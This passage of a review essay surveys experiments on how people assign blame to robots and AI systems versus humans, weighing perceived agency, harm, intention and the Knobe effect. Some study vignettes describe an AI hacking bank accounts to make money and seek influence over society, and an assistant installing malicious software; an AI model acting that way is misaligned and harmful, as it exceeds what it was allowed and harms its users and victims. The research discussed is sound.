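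The experiment doesn't clearly support the other half of the prediction, that harm counts for more when a machine is less sophisticated. The effect of the outcome didn't differ significantly between the three robots for judgments of either wrongness (p = 0.248) or blame (p = 0.274). But with only about 116 people per robot, the difference in this effect between the simplest robot and the other two would have had to exceed half a standard deviation to be significant, so the experiment could have missed quite a large difference.

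Kneer and Stuart also didn't vary whether the robot knew about the risk, so they couldn't measure whether the weight of knowledge depends on the robot's sophistication, which is the part of the reconciliation that most needs testing. The full regression by Zhang and colleagues showed no increase in the weight of intention with higher agency at the median level of harm, so it gives little reason to expect knowledge to matter less if Jarvis were a simple robot.

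A better test would describe Jarvis as a robot with high or low agency, and vary both what it knew and whether anyone fell ill. The test would need about 2,800 people, more than five times as many as Stuart and Kneer had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Stojilović and colleagues found between the taxi driver and the self-driving car.

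## The view that perceived agency changes how much blame a machine gets

People may blame a machine more when it seems to have more agency, even if they give harm and intention the same weight as before. Kneer and Stuart point out that it makes little sense to say a toaster should have known better than to start a fire. It makes more sense to say this of a robot that could have noticed the danger and stopped. On this view, how much blame a machine can deserve, if any, depends on its agency. People who blame the robot may also put less blame on whoever built or used it.

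Agency could simply raise the level of blame. But if a machine with no agency gets no blame whatever it does, agency must multiply the effects of harm and intention. Suppose that people rate harm (H) and intention (I) from 0 to 4 and agency (A) from 0 to 1, and that their judgments fit this invented equation:

Blame = A × (10H + 15I)

For a machine with an agency of 0.2, the weight of harm is 2 and the weight of intention is 3. At 0.8, they are 8 and 12. Both weights are four times as large, but intention still counts one and a half times as much as harm, so the balance hasn't shifted the way Zhang and colleagues predicted.

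### Robots that seem to have a mind

A label alone can change how much blame a machine gets. For *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short stories about accidents. In one, a metal rod impales the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant. Some people read that an "autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that a "fabrication machine" was. The two versions of each story were otherwise the same, and neither mentioned what the robot or machine had decided or known.

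In the first experiment, 145 people each read eight of the stories. On seven-point scales, they rated the robots 0.27 points higher than the machines for agency and 0.29 points higher for blame. In a second experiment with 143 people, the differences were 0.30 for agency and 0.35 for blame. These effects are small, but the wording also changed only slightly.

Perceived agency can account for about half of the extra blame. In the first experiment, each extra point of agency went with 0.57 more points of blame, so a label that adds 0.27 points of agency should add about 0.15 points of blame. Perceived experience can't account for the rest, because people saw almost none in either the robots or the machines. Perceived experience might still matter for a robot that seemed to have feelings.

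In their third experiment, Dawtry and Callan varied the robot's abilities instead of its label. Some of the 282 participants read about an armed humanoid robot with more sophisticated sensors, navigation and target tracking and less human oversight. The rest read about one with less sophisticated systems and more oversight. Participants rated the robot's agency before they read that it had fired during a military raid and that a girl had died, so her death can't have affected these ratings. Average agency was 4.24 for the more sophisticated robot and 3.15 for the other, and average blame was 3.53 and 2.95 respectively. Both blame averages were below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole disagreed that the robot was to blame, even when it was more sophisticated.

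Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, made an AI seem more human by giving it a personal life. In one story, a university uses an AI to decide which of its medical workers get Covid vaccines first, and the AI favors people of high status. Some participants read only about "an artificial intelligence", while others read about Tay, a tall 30-year-old who has a dog and likes coffee and hiking. Across this story and one about censored news, the humanlike version raised average blame of the AI from 2.36 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale.

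It also raised both perceived agency and perceived experience, so the extra blame could come from either. Joo's survey of 180 people, who read about incidents based on real ones, suggests that experience matters more. Each extra point of perceived experience was associated with 4.1 more percentage points of responsibility assigned to the AI, compared with 1.0 for each point of perceived agency. These are correlations, but Ladak and colleagues also found that perceived experience predicted whether people saw an AI as a moral agent. Blame may therefore depend on how much mind people see in a machine rather than on perceived agency alone.

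Joo's third experiment is weaker evidence. An AI called Tony, described as playing the guitar, got 10.2 percent of the responsibility for showing violent videos to a three-year-old, while an unnamed AI got 5.8 percent. The difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. A two-tailed test would give p = 0.085. The description also said that Tony could make intentional decisions, so people may have blamed him more because they thought he had shown the videos on purpose, without changing how much weight they gave to intention.

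### Whether more agency always means more blame

Blame may stop rising once a machine has enough agency. Kneer and Stuart found no significant difference in blame between the two more sophisticated versions of Jarvis. They suggest that the ability to form ideas about what people think and feel set both apart from the simplest version. But both also had more concepts and could hold a conversation, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

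*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, varied how much an AI decided for itself and found a similar pattern. In the first experiment, a user, Henry Brown, asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack into bank accounts. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than Henry, with ratings of 78.4 for the AI and 45.0 for Henry on scales from 0 to 100.

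The second experiment compared three versions of the story, each read by about 50 people. The table gives average blame.

| Who made the decisions | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

Letting the AI choose the means increased its blame by 26 points. Letting it choose the goal as well made no detectable difference, even though in this version the AI sought the money to gain more influence over society. The experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 11 points between the last two versions.

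"Agency" here refers to how much freedom the AI had, which differs from its meaning in most of the other studies. The AI was equally powerful in every version. Henry's conduct also changed, from telling the AI to break into the bank in the first version to only asking for money in the second. His blame would probably have fallen from 87 to 50 even with a human accomplice, so the fall doesn't show that the AI took blame away from him.

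### People who won't blame a machine

Averages like these can hide disagreement about whether anyone should blame a machine at all. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) reported three studies with 1,153 people, using stories in which an AI rejects a job applicant or decides that a hospital patient isn't an urgent case. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and its user deserved, and explained their ratings in their own words.

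The researchers then sorted the explanations. In 417, people treated the AI as something they could blame, for example because it "made the judgment". In 174, they rejected the idea, with statements such as "blame cannot be assigned to software". Other things being equal, the two groups' ratings of the AI were about 3.1 points apart, or half the scale. A regression accounted for 44 percent of the variance in blame for the AI when it included these explanations, and 3 percent when it didn't.

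Asking people whether machines can deserve blame after they have rated an AI's blame exaggerates how well their attitudes predict their ratings. Someone who has just given an AI no blame will naturally explain that software can't be blamed, which adds little information beyond the rating. It would be better to ask the question a week before people read the story.

Some participants' explanations suggest that perceived agency accounts for the disagreement. People who said that the AI was only following its programming, or who stressed its developers' role, blamed it 1.0 points less and the developer 0.5 points more. Lima and colleagues tried to test this by telling some participants that the AI had learned to make decisions without explicit rules from its developer. But this hardly changed how autonomous the AI seemed and had no significant effect on blame, so the question remains open.

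*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in civil cases involving generative AI. About 36 percent gave the AI itself some of the fault in at least one case. Those who saw more agency in AI were barely more likely to blame it. The correlation was 0.12, and the true value could easily be zero. However, participants rated the agency of the AI systems they used in daily life, not those in the cases, so this is a poor test of whether perceived agency affects blame.

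People also hold some AI systems responsible while insisting that they are only tools. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car has an AI warning system. After a crash, participants rated the AI 47 points more responsible if it had been active than if it had been inactive, on a scale from −100 to 100. It made no difference whether the AI spoke to the driver or made the steering wheel vibrate. A separate group of 194 people judged a similar warning system without AI, and they held it no more responsible when it was active than when it was inactive.

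If people blame a machine only when they see it as an agent, they shouldn't assign responsibility to something they call a tool. Perhaps the word "AI" suggests some agency even to people who would deny it if asked, as "autonomous robot" did in the accident stories. People still held the driver far more responsible for the crash than the AI, by 68 points.

### How much blame is left for people

Whether blame for a machine reduces blame for people depends partly on how researchers ask the question. Joo asked participants in two of the three studies to divide 100 percent of the responsibility between the AI and the people involved. In the experiment with Tony, the company's share fell from 29.5 to 23.2 percent when the AI seemed more human. In the experiment with Tay, participants rated each party on a separate scale, and blame for the company rose from 5.63 to 6.04, which wasn't a significant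 change.

The company's share of the blame can fall even if nobody blames the company any less. Suppose someone thinks the company deserves six units of blame and the AI deserves one. The company's share is then 86 percent. If the AI now seems to deserve three units and the company still six, the company's share drops to 67 percent.

When people rate the blame of machines and humans on separate scales, blaming the machine more mostly doesn't reduce the blame they give the humans. Dawtry and Callan found that people blamed a safety manager equally whether the accident involved a robot or a machine. In the story about the military raid, the commanding officer's blame rating was 5.02 with the more sophisticated robot and 5.03 with the other, while the robot operator's ratings were 4.73 and 4.90. Lima and colleagues found that people who thought they could blame the AI also blamed its developer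 slightly more.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from a company to a sufficiently sophisticated robot. Their participants thought it was more wrong for Shill & Co. to let the simplest robot manage its fields, and they tended to blame the company more, though the effect on blame narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). But people could judge the company more harshly without shifting any blame between it and the robot, because putting a robot that doesn't understand pollution in charge of fertilizer is more careless than using one that does.

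In the warning-system experiment, Longin and colleagues also found that people held the driver 28 points less responsible after a crash if the AI had been active. They concluded that drivers share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. However, the driver's responsibility also fell by 17 points when the active warning system had no AI, and the difference between 28 and 17 could easily be due to chance. A clearer difference is that people held the AI more responsible when it was active, but not the ordinary tool.

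Blame for a person can fall when a story mentions more actors. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had failed to test the AI properly, average blame for Henry fell from 50 to 36, even though the new story made him look worse by having him go shopping and leave the AI unsupervised. Blame for the AI hardly changed. In another experiment, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for Henry fell to 28, though he had done the same thing as before. Participants rated each actor on a separate scale, so they could blame the others without blaming Henry less.

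*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that when a human and an AI work together, people hold the human more responsible because the AI seems less autonomous. On this account, only the human seems free to question or overrule a decision, and it doesn't matter much whether the AI understands morality.

An AI isn't a legal person and can't be legally at fault, so people in court have to decide who should take its share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI couldn't bear any fault and asked them to divide it again. One juror had given 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the company had to answer for its AI, it would take on the AI's 15 percent,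 raising its share to 55. This juror instead reduced the company's share to 30 percent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 of the analysed judgments. In 71 of these, at least part of the AI's share later went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Many jurors may have scaled up the remaining shares to make the total 100 again, which for the juror above would have meant about 12, 47 and 41 percent. But in 26 judgments, the victim or the user got a larger share than scaling would explain. In most of the United States, victims who are partly at fault get less compensation, so blaming a machine could reduce what the person it harmed receives.

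### Whether harm and intention count differently

Most of these experiments could detect only a change in the level of blame. The jurors' cases were all accidents that harmed someone. The table lists the extra conditions the other experiments would have needed to show whether agency changes the weights.

| Experiments | What they could detect | What they would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Joo | Level of blame | Stories in which nobody suffers harm, and stories that state whether the AI meant to cause it |
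| Dawtry and Callan | Level of blame | Near misses, and robots that cause harm deliberately |
| Kneer and Stuart | Level of blame, and a large change in the weight of the outcome | Robots that don't know about the risk |
| Carro and Lagnado | Level of blame, with agency and intention changing together | Hacks that fail, and accidental losses at each level of agency |
| Lima and colleagues | Weight of the outcome, but not whether agency changes it | A description that really makes the AI seem more autonomous, and a stated intention |
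| Longin and colleagues | Effect of the outcome on responsibility for one kind of AI | Systems with more and less agency, and one that deliberately fails to warn the driver |

Researchers could reanalyze two existing datasets to learn a little more about the weight of harm, though not about the weight of intention. Joo's participants rated how much harm each incident had caused, so a regression could test whether harm counts for less when people see more mind in the AI. Dawtry and Callan published their data, and their 24 accidents probably differ in severity. If other people rated how harmful each accident was, researchers could check whether blame rises with harm more slowly for robots than for machines.

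The best evidence about harm comes from the hospital stories by Lima and colleagues, in which the patient either gets medication or dies. The death increased blame for the AI by about 0.3 standard deviations in one study and 0.4 in the other, and blame for the hospital by between 0.5 and 0.6. The increase for the AI is the opposite of the inverse outcome effect that Stuart and Kneer found with Jarvis. It also shows that people consider the outcome when they judge a machine's decision, though apparently less than when they judge the hospital that used the machine.

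Some participants also read that the AI had given the patient low priority because she was a woman, which is the closest thing to a bad motive in these studies. Averaged over the three studies, a discriminatory reason had almost no effect on blame for the AI but clearly increased blame for the developer. This could mean that people judge a machine mainly by the harm it causes and ignore its reasons, or that participants attributed the reason to the developer. The studies had no human decision-maker for comparison, and they could not test whether people would care more about the reasons of an AI with more agency.

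The outcome had a much larger effect in the experiment by Longin and colleagues. People held the active AI 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided a crash than when the car crashed, but held the driver almost equally responsible either way. The question was about responsibility, which can mean credit as well as blame, and an AI whose warning prevents a crash has contributed more to the result than one whose warning fails to. The gap therefore doesn't show that harm reduces blame. The researchers recruited participants for the two outcomes separately, but a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

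Carro and Lagnado come closest to comparing how a stated intention affects blame for humans and for AIs, because they also ran a version with the roles reversed, in which an AI instructs Henry and Henry hacks the bank himself. The table combines the results of both versions.

| What the actor did | Blame for an AI | Blame for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| Only told the other to make money | 26 | 50 |
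| Hacked the bank on its or his own initiative | 74 | 94 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's instructions | 47 | 87 |

Asking for a crime instead of money added 31 points of blame for the AI and 37 for the human. The difference between these increases is well within the margin of error, so a criminal intention seems to have counted about as much for the AI as for the human. The AI got less blame in both cases, by 24 to 30 points. This fits the idea that agency changes the level of blame but not the weight of intention.

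Following instructions, however, reduced blame by 26 points for the AI and only 7 for the human. This difference is about three times its standard error. Part of the difference may arise because blame for the human was already close to the maximum of 100. Carro and Lagnado think that people excuse the AI more because a human could have refused. If so, most of this excuse should disappear when people believe the AI could have refused too. An experiment could test this by adding a sentence saying that the AI had turned down similar requests before.

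## The view that judgments of intention and agency follow from the harm

People who see more agency in a machine often blame it more, which could mean that perceived agency leads to blame. But people may also see a bad result, condemn it, and then decide that the machine must have meant it, or must have the kind of mind that could mean it. Hidalgo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used ratings of intention to predict ratings of wrongness. If people partly infer intention from wrongness, those regressions partly treat an effect as a cause.

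### The Knobe effect

The best-known evidence for this view comes from stories about people. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

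In both versions the chairman foresees the side effect and doesn't care. Yet 82 percent of people said he harmed the environment intentionally, and only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result (77 and 30 percent) from 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers either into or out of the enemy's line of fire. Philosophers now call this difference the *Knobe effect*, and it is large and reliable. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the chairman story with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and got 90.5 and 7.5 percent.

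Knobe suggested that blame might be the reason. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good. The amount of praise or blame correlated at 0.53 with calling the side effect intentional. But this correlation combines the harm and help versions, so it could arise even if the two judgments were unrelated among people who read the same version.

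Judgments of blame and intention are related in the German data. Among people who read the harm version, those who called the harm intentional gave the chairman 5.34 out of 6 for blame, and those who didn't gave him 3.70. These ratings can't establish which judgment came first. But the second group condemned the harm fairly strongly without thinking it intentional, which people must be able to do if condemnation comes first.

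Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think respondents draw further conclusions about the chairman's attitudes. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Uttich and Lombrozo think the cause is whether he breaks a norm, moral or otherwise, rather than whether people condemn him. Judgments of intention and wrongness could then both follow from the broken norm without either causing the other, and the coefficient on intention would still be misleading.

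### How a backwards regression could imitate the shift

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people judge wrongness (W) from harm (H) and their own reaction to each story, and never consider intention (I):

W = 0.6H + reaction

They then infer intention from how wrong the act seems:

I = bW + noise

The noise is unrelated variation in the intention ratings and has the same spread as the reactions. Suppose also that people are reluctant to attribute intentions to a simple machine, so b is 0.2 for a low-agency machine and 0.5 for a high-agency one. A regression of wrongness on harm and intention then gives harm a weight of 0.6/(1 + b²) and intention a weight of b/(1 + b²).

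| | Weight of harm | Weight of intention |
|---|---|---|
| What people really do | 0.60 | 0 |
| Regression, low-agency machine | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Regression, high-agency machine | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Harm seems to carry less weight and intention more, as Zhang and colleagues predicted, even though nobody considered intention. Subject fixed effects wouldn't correct this, because the same person reacts differently to different stories.

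There is some evidence that people infer intention from harm more readily when a machine is more humanlike. In *You Did That on Purpose!*, Kegel and Ghanem (2024) found a Knobe effect for a human and an android (a robot made to look like a person), but not for a humanoid robot. However, a significant effect for only one of the robots doesn't prove that the two differ, and looking human isn't the same as having agency.

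This explanation fits the simplified equations of Zhang and colleagues better than their full regression. In the example, if b is below 1, intention gains weight whenever harm loses it. In the full regression, harm lost weight at the median ratings but intention didn't gain weight. The reverse account is therefore a strong objection to the claim about intention, which the data hardly supported anyway, and a weaker objection to the claim about harm.

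This view may be more useful for explaining how much intention people see. In the 2021 book, people rated a driverless car's accident as slightly more intentional than a human driver's. The falling-tree story gives the car no motive, so people may have inferred some intention from the bad result, or from the car breaking a norm that machines shouldn't make mistakes.

But harm alone doesn't always make an act seem intentional. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports a study that removed the mental terms from its stories and clarified the question about responsibility. People then saw more intention behind good consequences than bad ones, for both robots and humans. The paper suggests that people prefer charitable explanations when a story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind. If so, the chairman's saying "I don't care at all" may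 be an important part of the Knobe effect.

The inverse outcome effect that Stuart and Kneer reported is also hard to reconcile with the reverse account. If people started from the harm and inferred from it that the robot was guilty, they should have blamed the robot more when its fertilizer made people ill.

### The victim's mind

Harm can also change how much mind people see in the victim. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, reported four experiments in which people saw more mind in a patient in a vegetative state, a robot or a corpse after someone had intentionally harmed it. In the robot's case, a scientist stabbed it with a scalpel. People credited such victims with self-control and planning as well as feelings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*. In a fifth experiment, people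 saw less mind in a conscious adult when her boss abused her than when the boss behaved normally.

Ward and colleagues propose that people expect a wrong to have both a culprit and a victim, so they attribute a mind to a victim that lacks one. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the culprit, arguing that people who observe suffering infer that someone intended it, and infer more intention when the result is bad. The experiments with George can't confirm this claim about culprits, because George was the victim of the stabbing.

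The effect on victims also seems smaller than it first appeared. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated the George experiment with 429 people, then with 677 people and a slightly different story. The stabbing made people a little less sure that George couldn't feel pain but had no detectable overall effect on how much mind they saw in him. Describing George as able to detect and show emotions raised his perceived capacity for pain more than twice as much as stabbing him did.

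Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, also studied victims. They showed 253 participants pictures of a human or robotic figure with either a taser or a flower pointed at it. Participants saw more mind in the figure when it had a visible burn. Whether it faced a taser or a flower had no direct effect on how much mind they saw.

### The mind of a machine that does harm

In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, the same two researchers turned to robots as wrongdoers and compared two predictions. *Moral typecasting* theory holds that people see more agency in those who do good or evil than in those it is done to. Research on *dehumanization* suggests that people see those who behave badly as lacking part of a normal human mind.

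Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, first had 125 people read about a caregiver robot and an old man who trips. The robot either attacks the man or fails to support him. People saw less agency and consciousness in the robot that attacked. They also judged the attack far more wrong than the failure to support him, rating them 2.42 and 4.38 on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). But they didn't rate the attack as significantly more intentional (2.86 against 2.40 out of 7). If condemnation readily produced judgments of intention, the gap in intention ratings should have been larger.

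The second experiment showed 112 people a picture of the robot attacking the man with a club, reaching out to help him or not responding. The helpful robot scored 3.39 for experience, the ability to feel, compared with 2.67 for the attacker and 2.42 for the unresponsive robot. So the attacker didn't seem less able to feel than a robot that did nothing. The helpful robot's face may have looked afraid for the man, which could explain its higher score. Ratings of agency didn't differ significantly between the three robots.

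In the third experiment, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicks an old man in the back or runs over and kneels beside him as he falls. The kick reduced the agency, experience and consciousness that people attributed to the kicker, and there was no sign that this effect differed between the robot and the human.

However, people rated the attacks as *more* intentional than the attempts to help, at 5.89 against 4.71 in the pictures and 6.30 against 4.52 in the animations. The attacks could therefore seem more deliberate even though the robot's mind seemed poorer. These ratings don't show that people inferred intention from harm, because the experimenters had also changed what the robot was trying to do, and a kick in the back looks deliberate.

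Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, measured something closer to character. In their story, an assistant at a company either installs software as usual or disrupts its colleagues' work by deliberately installing malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The first study, with 720 people, described an unnamed chatbot or human assistant. The second, with 684, described an AI or human assistant called Ezal. People rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do bad things, such as breaking the law, and good things, such as saving someone in danger. The researchers call these ratings negative and positive moral agency.

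| Assistant | Negative moral agency, neutral act | Negative moral agency, immoral act | Positive moral agency, neutral act | Positive moral agency, immoral act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 4.45 | 3.58 |
| Human | 2.67 | 5.30 | 5.08 | 2.96 |
| Ezal, AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 4.71 | 3.16 |
| Ezal, human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 4.97 | 2.70 |

Manoli and colleagues write that the immoral act raised negative moral agency more for the chatbot than for the human, but in their averages it rose less for the chatbot (1.90) than for the human (2.63). For Ezal the rises were 2.79 and 2.88, which don't differ significantly. Wrongdoing clearly made people expect more wrongdoing from both machines and humans, but there is no good evidence that this effect is stronger for machines.

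In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025) asked about intention more directly. In their second experiment, 30 people learned good, bad or neutral stories about 18 real robots. For example, one robot reports children to the secret police, and another assembles orders at a warehouse. On a scale from −50 (mechanical) to 50 (intentional), robots with bad stories scored 9.7 points higher than those with neutral ones. Good stories raised the score by only 3.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

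The researchers compare this to the Knobe effect. But the difference between good and bad stories, about 6.5 points, is only about two standard errors from zero. Reporting someone to the police also sounds more like a decision than packing boxes does, whether or not it's wrong.

Negative stories about robots also made their neutral faces look more hostile, and changed the brain's response within about 180 milliseconds of a face appearing. This suggests that people quickly see bad intentions in a robot they already know to be bad. It offers little evidence of how they reached that view, because they had learned the stories before the brain recording began.

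### Less mind but more capacity for wrongdoing

These results conflict less than they seem, because the researchers asked about different things. The agency scale Swiderska and Küster used covers planning, self-control, memory, communication, influencing situations, understanding others and telling right from wrong. A robot that kicks an old man may seem good at planning but bad at understanding others or telling right from wrong. Suppose an attack raises ratings of planning and influencing situations by 1 point each and lowers ratings of understanding others and telling right from wrong by 3 points each. The average over the seven items then falls by 0.57, even though people think the robot is better able to carry out an attack.

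Negative moral agency would rise in the same case, because it measures how much bad behaviour people expect. Someone can expect much harm from a machine without thinking it has much of a mind. Intention ratings, by contrast, concern a single act.

This matters for the experiment by Zhang and colleagues because wrongdoing could easily lower two of its three agency ratings, self-restraint and telling right from wrong. If respondents had rated Alice after reading the stories, those who condemned her most might have given her the lowest agency ratings, making it seem that low agency caused harsh judgments.

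### What random assignment rules out

Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by describing Alice before respondents read about anything she had done, so the harm in the stories can't have changed which description respondents got. Joo's survey could still have the problem, because respondents rated the minds of AIs they already knew had caused harm.

It also helps to state the actor's knowledge in the story, as Stuart and Kneer did with Jarvis, because people's condemnation can't change the story.

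Random assignment can't show why the description has an effect. People may give more weight to the intentions of a high-agency Alice, or they may infer intentions more readily from the harm she does. Alice also appears in all nine stories, so the earlier ones may affect how respondents judge the later ones. Manoli and colleagues found that a single immoral act changed what people expected of an assistant, and by the last story Alice has already done eight questionable things. Randomizing the order of the stories would spread this effect evenly across them but wouldn't remove it.

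A study could separate the two explanations by stopping each story before the outcome, asking how intentional the action was, and only then revealing whether anyone got hurt. This would work for the falling tree, where nobody knows in advance that the van will hit a pedestrian, but not for the chairman, because the vice-president announces the harm before the program starts.

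## The conditions under which the shift appears

Zhang and colleagues found that people gave less weight to harm when a machine had more agency, while Stuart and Kneer found that people judged a robot by much the same standard as a human. The two experiments used different machines and wrongs, and respondents from different countries, so comparing their results can't show which difference mattered. That would take an experiment that changes one condition and keeps the others the same, and few researchers have run one.

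### What counts as agency

A machine can plan well without choosing its own goals, and it can plan and choose goals without knowing right from wrong. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) therefore distinguishes basic, autonomous and moral agency. Experiments often mix these kinds. Zhang and colleagues, for example, defined agency as the ability to plan and act, but one of their three measures of it was whether Alice could tell right from wrong.

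Ladak and colleagues measured agency separately from moral agency. Each participant rated 13 of 26 entities, which included 14 AI systems, an ant, a corporation and a rock. For agency, participants rated how well the entity could plan and control itself. For moral agency, they rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

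Among the AI systems, each extra point of perceived agency went with 0.28 more points of moral agency, and each extra point of perceived experience with 0.26. A second regression included all 26 entities, adding animals, people and objects. The slope for agency was 0.36 for AIs and 0.42 for the other entities, while the slope for experience was 0.10 for AIs and −0.01 for the others. Both regressions suggest that experience matters for AIs, though Zhang and colleagues found no reliable effect of it on the weights. But perceived agency and experience predict moral agency about equally well only in the regression limited to AIs.

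Perceived agency also explains little of why people see some AI systems as more responsible than others. Of the 14 systems, Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, had the highest average agency (39.4), and a robot puppy called Jennie had the lowest (21.9). At 0.28 per point, this gap would produce a difference of about 5 points in moral agency. The averages for moral agency were much further apart, from 23.2 out of 100 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 54.6 for Tesla's Full Self-Driving car, and Cicero's was the third lowest.

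Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see more moral agency in systems that could do serious harm. If so, an experiment comparing a self-driving car with a board-game program would vary potential harm as well as perceived agency.

Intelligence is harder to separate from agency, because people infer a machine's morals from its intelligence. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 people, and most of the studies were about an imaginary AI. In three of the studies, participants read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, and learned that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, whatever they were. This definition is close to what Zhang and colleagues meant by agency.

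Participants still thought that a more intelligent AI would understand moral norms better and care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. In one study's scenario, a breakthrough suddenly made an unintelligent agent highly intelligent. Ratings of the agent's moral understanding rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI on a seven-point scale. Ratings of moral motivation rose by 0.84 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI.

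People may therefore have been lenient towards the high-agency Alice after an accident because they assumed she cared about the victim. If so, their beliefs about her changed, but they could still have given harm the same weight. The intention ratings wouldn't show this because they measure whether Alice acted on purpose, not whether she cared. But people could also judge an accident more harshly if they thought Alice's better moral understanding meant she should have known better. Myers and Everett asked about an agent's character rather than a harmful act, so their studies can't show which effect is stronger. An experimenter could find out by comparing two equally good planners, one that cares about people and one that is indifferent to them.

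Carro and Lagnado found that once an AI could choose the means, letting it choose its goals as well made no detectable difference to blame. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, varied how visible the people behind a machine were. Their 1,002 American participants read about a train that has lost its brakes and will kill the four miners on board unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. When the story described only an advanced repair robot, 71.1 percent said it was permissible for the robot to divert the train. When the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, 61.8 percent said so (p = 0.029).

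The reminder about programming made people less willing to accept one death instead of four, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people judged less autonomous machines more by outcomes. However, besides making the robot seem less autonomous, the reminder may have led people to think about the engineers. Another group judged whether the engineers could permissibly program the robot to divert the train, and 62.9 percent said yes, almost the same share as for the programmed robot.

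One study of moral agency seems to support the shift more directly. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, asked people in China, before and after showing them the outcome, how acceptable it was for a human driver or an AI to decide who would die in an unavoidable crash. In the second experiment, where either the driver or a pedestrian had to die, people who saw more moral agency in the decision-maker were less likely to lower their rating after seeing the outcome, as one would expect if perceived agency made outcomes matter less. But participants already knew what the driver or AI had chosen when they rated its moral agency, and they saw more agency in those who made the utilitarian choice. Approval of the choice could therefore explain both the agency and the acceptability ratings. Dong and colleagues also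 didn't find this link in their first experiment, where the choice was between one pedestrian and two.

### What kind of wrong

In the 2021 book, people judged machines more harshly for accidents and humans more harshly for discrimination, but these stories differed in how deliberate the act seemed as well as in the kind of wrong. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, compared six kinds of wrong taken from *moral foundations theory*: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. The theory holds that moral judgments everywhere rest on a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and each wrong violates one of them.

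The researchers took 18 one-sentence descriptions of wrongs by humans and replaced the wrongdoer in each with a machine. For example, a weight-loss kiosk tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans, a robot referee makes bad calls to help its favoured team, and a robot turns its back while its user questions its work. For their second study, they rewrote the human versions to match the machine versions as closely as possible. Each of the 281 participants judged six acts, one for each kind of wrong, either all by humans or all by machines.

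On five-point scales, participants thought the machines' acts nearly as wrong as the humans' (3.41 against 3.56) but blamed the machines much less (2.34 against 3.88). They called 44 percent of the machines' acts intentional, compared with 82 percent of the humans'. They also thought the machines had much less ability to change what happened. A regression that controls for these and a few other ratings leaves only about 0.2 points of the 1.54-point gap in blame. So people could be blaming machines less mainly because they see less ability and intention in them, as one would expect if they judged machines and humans by the same mental-state standard. But participants rated blame first, so some may have chosen their other answers to fit that rating.

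A second regression tested whether each rating affected blame differently for machines than for humans. The table gives the difference between the machine and human coefficients for each rating, with an asterisk if the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. The coefficients are standardized, so every rating is in standard deviations.

| Kind of wrong | Intention | Ability | Wrongness |
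|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.027 | −0.374* | −0.455* |
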